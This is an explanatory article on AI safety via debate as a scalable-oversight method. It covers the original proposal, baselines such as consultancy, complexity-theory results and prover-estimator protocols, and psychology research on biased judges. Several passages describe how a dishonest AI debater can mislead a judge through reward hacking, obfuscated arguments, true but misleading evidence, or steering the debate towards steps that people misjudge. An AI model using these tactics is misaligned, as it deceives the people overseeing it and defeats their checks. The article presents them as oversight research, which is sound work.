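# The limits of debate as a method for finding truth and changing minds

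## What debate is supposed to do, and how its success is measured

A debate is an exchange in which two parties argue for opposed answers to a question. Courts, parliaments, schools and scientific societies all hold debates, under quite different rules. A barrister argues for the client, a student debater for whichever side the organisers assign, and a scientist usually for something she believes. In 2018 three artificial intelligence (AI) researchers proposed a form of debate in which two AI systems argue against each other and a person or a weaker AI system decides which is right.

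People want a debate to bring out the true answer and to change the minds of those who think otherwise. A debate can often do both. But judges who already lean the right way can reach a true verdict without any of them changing their minds, and a good speaker with a weak case can persuade a whole audience.

Whether a debate succeeds also depends on whose mind we consider. The *debaters* argue for an answer, chosen or assigned. The *judge* hears or reads the arguments and decides which answer is right. An *audience*, if there is one, listens without giving a verdict, though its members may vote later. A parliamentary debate can inform the people who watch it without changing either speaker's mind. A classroom debate may matter only to the student who had to prepare a case she disliked.

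### Accuracy and changed minds

Accuracy is the share of judgments that match the known correct answer. It differs from the number of people who change their minds. If 50 of 100 judges hold the right answer before a debate, and during it 20 switch from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong, then 30 judges have changed their minds, but accuracy has risen by 10 percentage points, from 50% to 60%.

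Suppose 100 judges hear a debate and half of them start with the right answer. If 10 switch from wrong to right and 20 from right to wrong, 30 have changed their minds and accuracy has fallen to 40%. If 15 switch each way, 30 have again changed their minds, but accuracy stays at 50%, and anyone who compared only the totals before and after would conclude that the debate had no effect.

The change in accuracy also depends on how many judges start out right. In the original example, 40% of the mistaken judges corrected themselves and 20% of the correct judges switched to the wrong answer. If the same rates hold in a group where 90 of the 100 judges start out right, 4 of the 10 mistaken judges correct themselves, 18 of the 90 correct ones switch to the wrong answer, and accuracy drops from 90% to 76%. The two effects cancel when two-thirds of the judges start out right. A debate with these rates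 therefore raises accuracy in any group that starts below that level and lowers it in any group that starts above it, so a reported gain of 10 points partly reflects the judges' initial accuracy.

This is why researchers are interested in a judge's *prior belief*, meaning what the judge thought before hearing the arguments. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked judges for an answer both before and after the debate. About half of the judges were set up to begin with a true belief about the general topic and half with a false one, so that reversals could be counted in both directions. On the topic of supersonic aircraft, for example, a judge who thought that none had ever existed would probably also take the false side of a narrower question about American policy in the 1970s. The judges also rated their confidence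 from 0 to 100, since a person can keep an answer but hold it less firmly. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had earlier reported both accuracy and belief reversals for claims about COVID-19.

### The proposal for AI systems

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, started from a problem of supervision. Developers train AI systems partly on people's ratings of what the systems do, and this breaks down when the answers become too complicated for the raters to assess. *Scalable oversight* is the name for methods meant to let weaker supervisors check the work of more capable AI systems, and debate is one candidate. In its simplest form it is a game with five steps:

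1. Two AI systems, which may be copies of a single model, receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A judge reads the exchange and decides who won, under an instruction such as to pick the debater who said the most useful true thing.
5. The winner receives a reward at the loser's expense, and training adjusts the systems so that they win more often.

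Debate is most interesting when the two answers conflict, but Irving and colleagues let the debaters choose their answers, so both may choose the same one. They did not want to reward a system for defending a falsehood it had been assigned. Many later experiments assign the sides instead. Debate is also a way to train the system, which can afterwards stop at the second step and give its answer without debating.

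Irving and colleagues illustrated debate with a question about where to go on vacation. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. The first debater replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks, and if the first has no reply, Bali wins. The judge has heard nothing about beaches or Alaskan summers, because the debate follows only one branch of the huge tree of points and counterpoints that would make up a complete case for either place. If both debaters are strong, each will have steered towards the branch that serves it best, so the outcome on that branch is evidence about the rest. Irving and colleagues compared this to the board game Go, where a novice who could never name the best move can still watch two strong programs play the position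 out and count the score. They supported the comparison with an analogy from complexity theory.

Two of the rules would seem odd in a human debate. First, a debater who proposes Alaska and switches to Hawaii after the opponent proposes Bali should lose, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. People discussing a question learn from each other and change their positions, but neither debater here is meant to be persuaded. Second, a debater needs to expose only one flaw in the other side's case, whereas competitive debaters lose credit for every argument they leave unanswered. Irving and colleagues worried that judges might not accept this second rule. If a debater makes one moving point and one weak one, and the opponent refutes the weak one, the judge may still believe the moving one.

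"Debate" can also refer to methods in which several models discuss a question in turn and then take a majority vote. Elasky and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, distinguish these methods, which have no judge to convince, from debate before a judge.

### Lies and refutations

The proposal rests on one claim from Irving and colleagues, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and training should push them towards that strategy.

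"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the method with a picture of a cat that the debaters can see and the judge cannot. Each debater may say anything and may reveal a single pixel. The honest debater marks a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. The liar, who claims the picture shows a dog, cannot admit that it is an eye and says it is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. The liar has to keep inventing lies that fit the surrounding details, while the honest debater chooses which details to question. Eventually they disagree about one pixel, and the judge can look at it. Debate depends on this final check. If two people argue about a coin toss that only they saw, the judge has nothing to check, and the honest one has no advantage.

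Irving and colleagues presented the claim as an empirical one that may hold for some questions and judges but not others. They also conceded that training a powerful system to be convincing sounds a lot like training it to deceive. The reward depends only on the judge's verdict. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a training game in which an AI judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the system that wrote the solution, that system earned 0.75 and its critic 0.25, before any penalties for length or format, whether or not the solution was correct. A system can therefore raise its score without getting better at the task, a failure known as *reward hacking*.

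To detect it, experimenters have to measure correctness separately, and plain accuracy can mislead them. A judge who accepts every answer is 75% accurate if three-quarters of the answers are right. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues instead used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for all four combinations of right or wrong answers and accepting or rejecting verdicts. By convention, it is zero for a judge who accepts everything.

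### Why the judges' psychology matters

A refutation counts only if the judge accepts it, so the claim about lies depends largely on judges. If a debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the opponent may have a sound reply whose premises both debaters accept but the judge does not. Psychologists call the tendency to rate an argument by whether one believes its conclusion, instead of by its logic, *belief bias*. Irving and colleagues listed it first among their reasons to worry.

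Irving and Askell (2019) made this the centre of a research programme in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, where they described debate as an amplifier. A judge who corrects his biases when somebody points them out can reach better answers than he could alone, but a judge who welcomes whatever confirms his bias will reward debaters for feeding it, and training will then produce debaters who are good at that. Irving and Askell therefore proposed a threshold of ability above which debate works and below which it makes things worse. They called the threshold an intuition, allowed that it might differ from question to question, and did not claim to know on which side of it people fall.

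They therefore asked social scientists how well people judge debates without training, and whether researchers can identify good judges, ideally with a test that doesn't require knowing the right answers. They also asked whether people who judge well on one subject judge well on another, whether practice helps, and which kinds of question people answer most reliably. Other questions were whether some rules of argument, such as allowing only calm, factual statements, make judging easier, and how groups of judges compare with individuals. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a result in probability, a majority vote can be much more accurate than the individual judges if each is right slightly more than half the time, but less accurate than they are if each is right slightly less than half the time.

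Language models in 2019 could not sustain a debate, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play all the parts. They wanted a task where the experimenter knows the true answer and the false one is plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge, but the judge needs a few facts to check, and neither debater should be able to write out a full proof within the limit. A debater's manner or timing should not reveal who is lying. The liars must also be skilled, because clumsy liars will make debate look safer than it is.

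Debate is meant for questions on which there is no other source of truth, but experimenters can score it only when they already know the answer. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute raised the related objection that results from questions with clearly right and wrong answers may not carry over to less clear-cut ones.

Irving and Askell describe an informal trial in which two experts debated a point in theoretical computer science before a lay judge. The judge sided with the liar because they had misunderstood the question, not because of skilful rhetoric. The honest debater heard little from the judge and didn't notice the misunderstanding. In the next trial, the judge could ask questions throughout. Others have since responded to the call for experiments. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*,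 Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that manipulative styles of argument make judges more likely to favour the side that uses them.

### What the comparison was

Suppose judges who hear a debate answer 70% of the questions correctly. Whether that is a good result depends on how well they would have done without the debate, and researchers have used several different baselines for that comparison.

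In *direct answering*, the judge sees the question and the candidate answers and decides alone. This measures what the judge already knew or could work out, much as asking for prior beliefs does. How hard this baseline is to beat depends on the experiment's design. Many experiments use *information asymmetry*, in which the debaters can see evidence, such as a text, that the judge cannot. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about science fiction stories from which the judge saw only short quotations. General knowledge didn't help, and in 91% of the debates the judge's opening estimate lay between 45% and 55%. A judge answering directly would do about as well as guessing, and a few well-chosen quotations could be enough to do better. Because this baseline can be so easy to beat, it is useful that Kenton, Siegel and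 colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested direct answering both without the text and with the judge reading all of it. They also objected that a hidden text is a poor model of the gap between people and very capable AI systems, because that gap will also extend to reasoning and skill.

Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, which Michael and colleagues introduced. In consultancy, one adviser argues to the judge with no opponent, and the judge can ask questions. The experimenters assign the adviser the right answer half of the time and the wrong answer otherwise. They intended consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human ratings, where a system learns to sound right to people who cannot tell whether it is. The even split also matches debate, where one of the two sides is right. Khan and colleagues ensured this split in *Debating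 with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) by running every consultancy for both answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

But few people would consult an adviser who was wrong half of the time. A judge who believes everything such an adviser says scores 50%, and would score 80% with an adviser who was right 80% of the time. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that a method of oversight should have to beat simply deferring to the model. In *open consultancy*, the adviser chooses which answer to defend. Elasky and colleagues consider this the cleaner test because nobody has to argue for an assigned falsehood. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*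 (Arnesen and colleagues, 2024) added *double consultancy*, in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer and neither side rebuts the other, so any advantage debate has over it must come from the rebuttals.

With invented figures, the same debate at 70% looks like this:

| Comparison | What the judge has | Accuracy | Lead of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, assigned answer | One adviser, wrong half of the time | 58% | +12 |
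| Direct answering, without the text | The question and two answers | 60% | +10 |
| Double consultancy | A case for each answer, no rebuttals | 68% | +2 |
| Open consultancy | One adviser, right 80% of the time, whom the judge always believes | 80% | −10 |
| Direct answering, with the text | Everything the debaters can read | 90% | −20 |

A paper would seem to show that debate succeeds if it reported only the top row, and that it fails if it reported only the bottom row. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues thought consultancy with assigned answers was probably a weak baseline. They said they would be more impressed if debate made judges significantly more accurate than judges who answer without the text, or even at least as accurate as judges who have read it, but they reported that their results showed neither.

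## When an honest debater should win, in theory

Economists studied how opposed interests can help a poorly informed judge long before anyone proposed debates between AI systems. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) models parties who try to influence a decision by supplying verifiable information, which means they can withhold facts but can't make them up.

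Suppose an arbitrator has to set a fair price for a house, and a surveyor has scored its condition from 1 to 10. Only the seller appears, and he has the survey. A shrewd arbitrator can learn the score without hearing from the buyer. A seller with a 10 will show it, so the arbitrator can infer that a seller who shows nothing has at most a 9. A seller with a 9 therefore gains by showing it too, and so on down the scale. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition may be unnecessary when the decision-maker is this sophisticated and well informed. Here, the arbitrator has to know that the survey exists, that the seller has it and that he wants a high price.

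A naive arbitrator infers nothing from silence. If she assumes a score of 5 whenever she sees no survey, sellers with a 2 or a 3 keep quiet and the price comes out too high. Adding a second party doesn't necessarily help, because an estate agent on commission would keep quiet too. Suppose instead that the buyer also has a copy of the survey. The buyer gains by showing it when the true score is below 5, and the seller gains by showing it when the score is above 5. Either of them can secure the correct price by showing everything, and since one's gain is the other's loss, neither can do better than that. The arbitrator only has to read what they show her, so sufficiently opposed interests can make up for a judge's lack of sophistication.

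The result depends above all on the ban on forgery. If the seller could forge a survey showing a 10 and the buyer could forge one showing a 1, the arbitrator would learn nothing from either. Each party must also have the facts that favor it, and the judge must have time to consider everything relevant. AI debaters can lie, and people will want to ask them questions that involve far more facts than any judge could read.

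### One path through a very large tree

Irving and colleagues dealt with both difficulties by having the debaters narrow their disagreement until it reaches something the judge can check. In one of their examples, Alice claims that there are 26 prime numbers below 100. There are 25, so Bob disputes her claim. Alice must then split her total between the two halves of the range, and she says 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 to 99. The 15 is right, so Bob challenges the 11, which she splits in turn, and so on. Because her two numbers must add up to a false total, at least one of them is always false. After seven splits, Alice may be defending the claim that 77 is prime. The judge, who until then has only had to add, can refute this by dividing 77 by 7.

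Doubling the range adds one more division, so a debate about all the primes below 2 to the power of 100 would need about a hundred divisions, even though nobody could test every number in that range. As in the vacation example, the debate follows one branch of a tree, which here has a leaf for every number. If Alice's total is right and she answers honestly throughout, Bob will end up at a true claim whichever halves he challenges.

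The general form of the argument comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. It replaces the human judge with a computer program that never makes a mistake but must run in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The questions the program can answer alone form the class P. If an AI system supplies an answer with evidence for the program to check, the questions form the class NP. A debate with two statements, in which Alice wins if she can make a statement to which Bob has no good reply, allows still harder questions. Irving and colleagues showed that if the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, a debate can settle any question in PSPACE.

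PSPACE contains every question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting primes belongs to it, since a computer can test the numbers one after another and remember only the running total. So does perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Most complexity theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

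The theorem assumes *optimal play*, meaning that each debater always makes the best move, given that the opponent will do the same. To play optimally in the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which of Alice's two figures is false, so he needs the true count in each half. For numbers up to 200 binary digits long, the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite would take around 10 to the power of 30 steps. The judge's work stays small, but the theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

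### True statements that mislead

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, returned to debaters who gain nothing by lying and limited how much the judge can take in. In their *feature debate*, the world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the question asks for some quantity that depends on them. Both debaters see the whole list. They state their answers, then each reveals one feature per round for a fixed number of rounds. The judge can check any one feature, and a debater would be penalized if the opponent exposed a lie, so the model allows only true statements. The judge then averages the answer over all the worlds that fit the revealed features. The debater whose answer is closer to her estimate wins, by an amount that depends on how much closer it is.

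If the answer depends on no more features than there are rounds, the honest debater can reveal all of them in his own turns, and truth wins as it did with the naive arbitrator. If it depends on even one more feature, truth is no longer guaranteed to win. Kovařík and Carey constructed questions for which the worst-case error is as large as the scale allows, and others for which the average error is half the scale.

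An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. A company's accounts are honest, but a judge starts out thinking honesty and fraud equally likely. Ten modest facts support honesty, each of which doubles the odds of honesty, and two striking coincidences suggest fraud, each of which divides those odds by eight. Someone who knew all twelve facts would multiply the odds by 1,024 and divide them by 64, which gives 16 to 1, or 94%, in favour of honesty. If each side may make only two statements, the honest debater multiplies the odds by 4 and the other divides them by 64. The judge ends at 1 to 16, or 6%, even though both debaters told her only true things. With six statements each she would be back at 50%, and she would need to hear all ten facts from the honest side to reach 94%.

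Kovařík and Carey consider independent evidence of this sort a favourable case. The order of the statements makes no difference, and the error depends only on how much evidence each side has left when time runs out. The error can still be large if one side has many small points and the other has a few big ones.

A debater can also use true statements to waste an opponent's time. Suppose a medicine is unsafe if either of two patients died in a trial without an innocent explanation. An innocent explanation requires two facts: an autopsy found that heart disease killed the patient, and the disease began before the trial. The judge gives each death a 1% chance of having happened and each explanatory fact a 10% chance of being true. In reality, both patients died and both deaths have an innocent explanation. Each debater may make two statements.

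| Fact revealed | Side that reveals it | Judge's belief that the medicine is safe |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 98% |
| The first patient died | Dishonest | 1% |
| Heart disease killed the first patient | Honest | 10% |
| The second patient died | Dishonest | 0.1% |
| The first patient's disease began before the trial | Honest | 1% |

The honest debater needs two statements to answer each one-statement accusation, so he falls further behind with every round. Speaking first or last would not help him. If each side had four statements, he could establish all four explanatory facts, and the judge would be certain that the medicine is safe. The judge is partly at fault for treating the facts as if they were drawn at random, when a shrewder judge would expect a hostile debater to look for deaths.

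On other questions, the judge keeps changing her mind until the end. Suppose she has to decide whether an even number of four switches are on, and she believes each has only a 1% chance of being on. All four are on. As the debaters reveal the switches one at a time, her belief in "even" moves from 96% to 3%, then to 98%, to 1% and finally to 100%. If time runs out after the third switch, she is 99% sure of the wrong answer. From cases like this, Kovařík and Carey concluded that a debate is probably far from tracking the truth if reversing the order in which the debaters speak changes the result a great deal.

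Kovařík and Carey also found conditions under which a short debate does well. If the answer depends mostly on a few features and each further feature matters half as much as the one before, the largest possible error shrinks steadily with each round, even when each statement reveals only one binary digit of one feature. Feature debate is a deliberately limited version of debate, in which debaters cannot make a summarising claim such as "this brown patch is the dog's ear" and then have to defend it. They thought such claims are probably critical to debate's success.

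### Obfuscated arguments

When debaters make high-level claims, someone must again find out which claim is false. The PSPACE theorem dealt with that by giving the debaters unlimited computing power. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people of ordinary ability, who argued about physics problems before human judges. The dishonest debaters found one loophole after another, and Barnes and Christiano closed several by changing the rules. To stop evasion, they made debaters state explicit claims and then settled one disputed claim at a time. To stop a debater from choosing later what an ambiguous word had meant, they proposed *cross-examination*, in which the opponent questions a separate copy of the debater that does not know how the debate has gone.

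Barnes and Christiano also proposed a change to the scoring. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, the honest debater says so, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the winner is whoever looks better once the truth is known, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. They proposed scoring each debater by the logarithm of the probability he gave to what turned out to be true. The dishonest debater then scores about 0.02 points more than the honest one when the claim is true and about 5.3 fewer when it is false, so he loses on average.

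They had no fix for what they called *obfuscated arguments*, which are long arguments for a false conclusion whose error neither the honest debater nor the judge can locate. For example, an argument might have 100 plausible steps, one of which is false. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong, much as a physicist knows a perpetual motion machine will fail before she has found the flaw in its design. But when the judge asks which step is false, the debater can only say that each has about a 1% chance of being false.

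The judge could examine steps at random. If she checks ten of the 100, she has a 10% chance of finding the error. If she began by thinking that half of all such arguments contain one, finding ten sound steps lowers her estimate for this argument only to 47%. But an honest argument can look exactly the same. It may also have 100 steps, and a dishonest opponent can say that one of them must be wrong although he cannot tell which. The judge will reject sound arguments if she believes such complaints and accept obfuscated ones if she dismisses them.

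Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it has factors, but nobody knows what they are. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of the claims is false, but an honest debater who could always tell which would be able to factor the number, and a widely used form of encryption relies on that being difficult. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this argument would fool anyone, since a judge can learn that failing to find a factor proves very little. They were more worried about the physics questions. For every one they studied, they believed a debater could construct an obfuscated argument that looked like an honest one.

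A debater can construct such an argument without knowing where the error is, or even whether his answer is wrong. He picks a supporting claim that is probably true if his answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He argues that the claim is true and that his answer follows from it, then defends the claim in the same way. After enough repetitions, he is either defending something true or has collected so many false premises that he can derive almost anything from them.

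Some long arguments can still be checked by sampling their steps. Suppose the conclusion of a 100-step argument fails only if at least 20 steps are false. If it does fail, a judge who examines ten steps at random will find a false one about 90% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that one can trust an argument if it is short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors, but they believed that many important decisions have no such argument behind them. An expert's confidence may come from long experience with concepts that a layperson lacks. If she has to argue without them, her case becomes much longer, and she may no longer be able to find the errors in it herself.

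### Protocols for debaters with limited power

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, responded with a format in which one debater writes out every step of the argument, the other names one step that he considers wrong, and the judge checks that step. They proved that the honest side can win this debate with a polynomial amount of computation, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument. For example, AI systems could draft long contracts, and human raters would see only a few sentences from each.

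Bob reads all 100 steps, and the theory assumes he can predict what a person would say about each, so he can find the one that is false. The liar in the RSA-2048 example can no longer simply assert "no factor below X". He would have to write out the divisions that support it, and there are far too many.

The honest debater faces the same requirement. This kind of debate covers only arguments that an AI system can write out and that a person could, in principle, check by reading from beginning to end. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation may be short in a form that an AI system can judge, but far too long for an AI system to produce in a form that a person can judge. This is the same difficulty the expert faced. The requirement also removes the attraction of the original proposal, which was that nobody had to produce the whole tree.

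Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to keep the tree and changed what Bob has to do. He no longer has to find the false step. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is "yes".
2. Alice breaks the question into a few smaller claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for these claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
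4. Alice chooses a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat the last three steps on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

Alice is rewarded when Bob's later probabilities, or the person's final judgement, differ from his earlier estimate in the direction she named, and she loses when they differ in the other direction. Her gains are Bob's losses. She also receives a starting reward that depends on how closely Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

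In the argument with one false step in 100, Bob can say that the conclusion is false and that each step, taken alone, has a 99% chance of being true. Alice gains only if she can show that one of these figures is wrong. If she doesn't know where the error is either, whichever step she picks will be true 99% of the time, as Bob said, so her average gain is zero. Bob can therefore defeat an obfuscated argument without finding the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice cannot tell from the truth on average, using not much more computation than Alice. But the computation he needs rises steeply with the number of claims he must consider at once. It includes a factor of 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to split her argument a little at a time.

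Because Bob can be vague, he can also cast doubt on honest arguments. The protocol therefore guarantees a win for an honest Alice only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims change the conclusion only slightly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number ρ (rho). If each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ times ε of being wrong. In their example, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the question is what the majority found. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be mistaken to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. For a chain of 100 steps that all have to be true, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can be enough to make the conclusion wrong.

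Stability also affects how much work the protocol takes. Suppose Alice splits a chain of 128 steps in half seven times. Each claim then depends on two others and ρ is 2 at every level, but the theorem guarantees her an average reward of only 1/256. To keep a liar's gains below that, Bob has to estimate so precisely that it multiplies his work by more than 65,000. Reading all 128 steps would take far less work. The protocol saves work only when the argument is much more stable than a chain. A conclusion supported by many separate pieces of evidence may be that stable, but most mathematical proofs are not.

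If every argument that Alice can find for a true answer is unstable, she loses on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this unavoidable because the protocol cannot distinguish true from false arguments of that kind, and they prefer rejecting a true argument to accepting a false one. They require stability only for an honest prover to win, so a liar cannot avoid losing by making an unstable argument. The guarantee for an honest Alice also requires her to know the answers to all the smaller claims that come up. Their theorem about training applies once the systems have settled into a suitable equilibrium, in which neither can do much better by changing its strategy after Alice has committed to hers. Developers could at least notice a failure, because Alice's average reward would stay below a known level.

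The proof's history is a reason for some caution. According to the version dated July 2026, an earlier preprint contained an error in its main theorem that came from its definition of stability. Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected the mistake and are now co-authors.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how little of a debate the judge needs to read. It models a computation as a circuit of gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the number of a gate whose output he says is wrong. In a circuit with a million gates, that number is about 20 bits long. The judge reads it, then reads the gate's output and two inputs to check whether they fit together, for a total of about 23 bits. Squaring the number of gates only doubles the length of the gate's number, so with a trillion gates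 the judge reads about 43 bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved that if the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge must read at least about 20 bits. Their theorem shows that the number of bits sufficient for the judge grows with the logarithm of the input's length, multiplied by a constant that depends on the problem. This is weaker than the claim in their conclusion that about 20 bits are enough for an input of this size, however complex the problem. The result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and they list limited debaters among their open questions.

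The second debater may not even be needed. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras turned to competing debaters in 2023 because the best-known theorems about checking a single powerful system, or prover, fail when the computation has to consult a source whose inner workings nobody can inspect, such as human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) presents protocols with a single prover for computations that consult such a source.

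### What the judge must be able to understand

These protocols all end with somebody judging a small claim, but some ideas may not break down into claims the judge can understand. Two debaters in 1800 might argue before a physician about whether doctors carry childbed fever between patients on their hands. The true explanation involves living things too small to see, and the physician has never heard that such things cause disease. Bad air, the false explanation, takes one sentence to state and agrees with what he learnt as a student. Some of the best evidence, such as a comparison of hospital wards over several years, would take longer to collect than any debate could last.

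But the physician only has to judge which side's claims are more plausible, and he can do that without mastering bacteriology. The honest debater can start by asking why the death rate is so much higher in one ward than in another under the same roof, if both have the same air. She can then offer her new theory once the old one looks doubtful. Her full case has many parts, but this matters little because her opponent has to choose one to attack, and the debate then stays on that part.

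This is a good reply if the physician keeps listening. If he decides after the first exchange, the debater arguing for bad air wins, and training would reward that debater. The honest debater can start slowly and still win only if showing the flaws in a familiar falsehood takes less of the judge's time and patience than persuading him of it. That is a version of the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and no theorem about ideal judges can establish it for people. The reply also assumes that people can follow any idea if someone divides it into small enough steps, but Barnes and Christiano think that experts are justified in being 90% confident of far more answers than they could support, in a reasonable time, with an argument whose every step a layperson can verify.

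### Random and systematic errors

Real judges will get some of the small claims wrong even when they understand them. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras allowed for this by letting human answers vary at random. In their example, a researcher asks an AI system to review the studies of caffeine and learning and to leave out any with a clear methodological flaw. Alice leaves out one study and states that 75% of people would say it has such a flaw. If Bob objects, the judge asks a number of human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

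The number of raters this takes depends on how sensitive the final answer is to small shifts in human opinion, not on the length of the argument. With the constants in the published protocol, one disputed step would require millions of judgements even when the answer is fairly insensitive to such shifts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose those constants to make the proof work, so the figure is a poor guide to how many judgements a practical version would need.

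The protocol as a whole gives the right answer at least 60% of the time, and repeating it can improve on that. If the runs are independent, the majority answer from 101 runs is right about 98% of the time. Taking a majority vote of human raters reduces random error in the same way, but it makes a systematic error more likely to decide the result. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if a common misconception gives each of 101 independent raters a 60% chance of misjudging a step, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time.

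In the caffeine example, a larger sample of raters gives a better estimate of how many people would call the study flawed. But if most people misunderstand the study's statistical method, they may call it flawed when it is sound, and Alice has to predict their mistake to win. Under the theorem, their mistake doesn't count as an error, because human judgement is the standard of correctness. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate can work when human judgement is wrong on some subset of questions.

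Kovařík and Carey suggested modelling a biased judge as one with the wrong prior belief. In the example of the company accounts, the full evidence favoured honesty by 16 to 1. A judge who began at 99 to 1 against the company would hear all twelve facts, reason about them perfectly and still put the chance that it was honest at only 14%. A hundred judges with the same prior belief would all reach the same figure. More debate helps such a judge only if there are more facts to reveal, and it can correct her completely if the facts settle the question, as they did with the medicine.

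A debater who knows about a systematic error can also steer the debate towards it. Suppose people misjudge 1% of the steps in a sound argument of 1,000 steps. A judge who examined one step at random would be misled 1% of the time. But in a doubly-efficient debate the opponent chooses the step, so he can pick one of the ten that she would misjudge.

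## Experiments on one person who hears a case against their view

Theoretical models of debate allow a judge to start with a wrong belief, but they usually assume that she weighs the evidence on both sides in the same way. To test whether people do this, psychologists have given them evidence or arguments against something they believe. Usually nobody answers the speaker, so these experiments cover only half of a debate, but they show how a listener treats a single argument, which every debate depends on.

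### Biased assimilation and backfire

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, recruited 48 undergraduates, half of whom supported capital punishment and half of whom opposed it. Each student read about two studies, made up by the experimenters, of whether the death penalty deters murder. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with different laws. One found that the penalty deterred murder and the other found the opposite. The experimenters swapped the methods for some students, so that neither conclusion always came from the better design. Students found the study that agreed with them more convincing. After reading both, supporters said they had become more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents said they had become more opposed to it.

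This uneven treatment of evidence is called *biased assimilation*. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) examined how it happens in two experiments. People spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, searched harder for ways to refute them and judged them weaker. This scrutiny is reasonable in itself, but people don't apply it to arguments they like, so a judge who hears two equally flawed cases may find the flaws in only one.

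The evidence that people leave with more extreme views is weaker. Lord and colleagues asked the students how much their attitudes had changed, and people may be poor judges of that. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found substantial biased assimilation, using essays on two controversial issues. People also reported that their views on capital punishment had become more extreme, but comparing their attitudes before and after reading did not show this. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, separated people who moved from a moderate position to an extreme one from people who moved from neutral to moderate. They found that some people moved from moderate to extreme after seeing mixed evidence, but not often. They also suggested that thinking about the subject could be enough to produce the effect, whatever the evidence was.

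A *backfire effect*, in which correcting a falsehood makes a person believe it more, is a more alarming possibility because it doesn't require mixed evidence. In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) had people read mock news articles containing a politician's misleading claim, which some versions then corrected. When the claim was about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, conservatives who read the correction believed the claim more strongly than conservatives who didn't. Nyhan and Reifler found a backfire effect in two of their five studies. If the effect were common, debaters could strengthen people's belief in a falsehood by correcting it.

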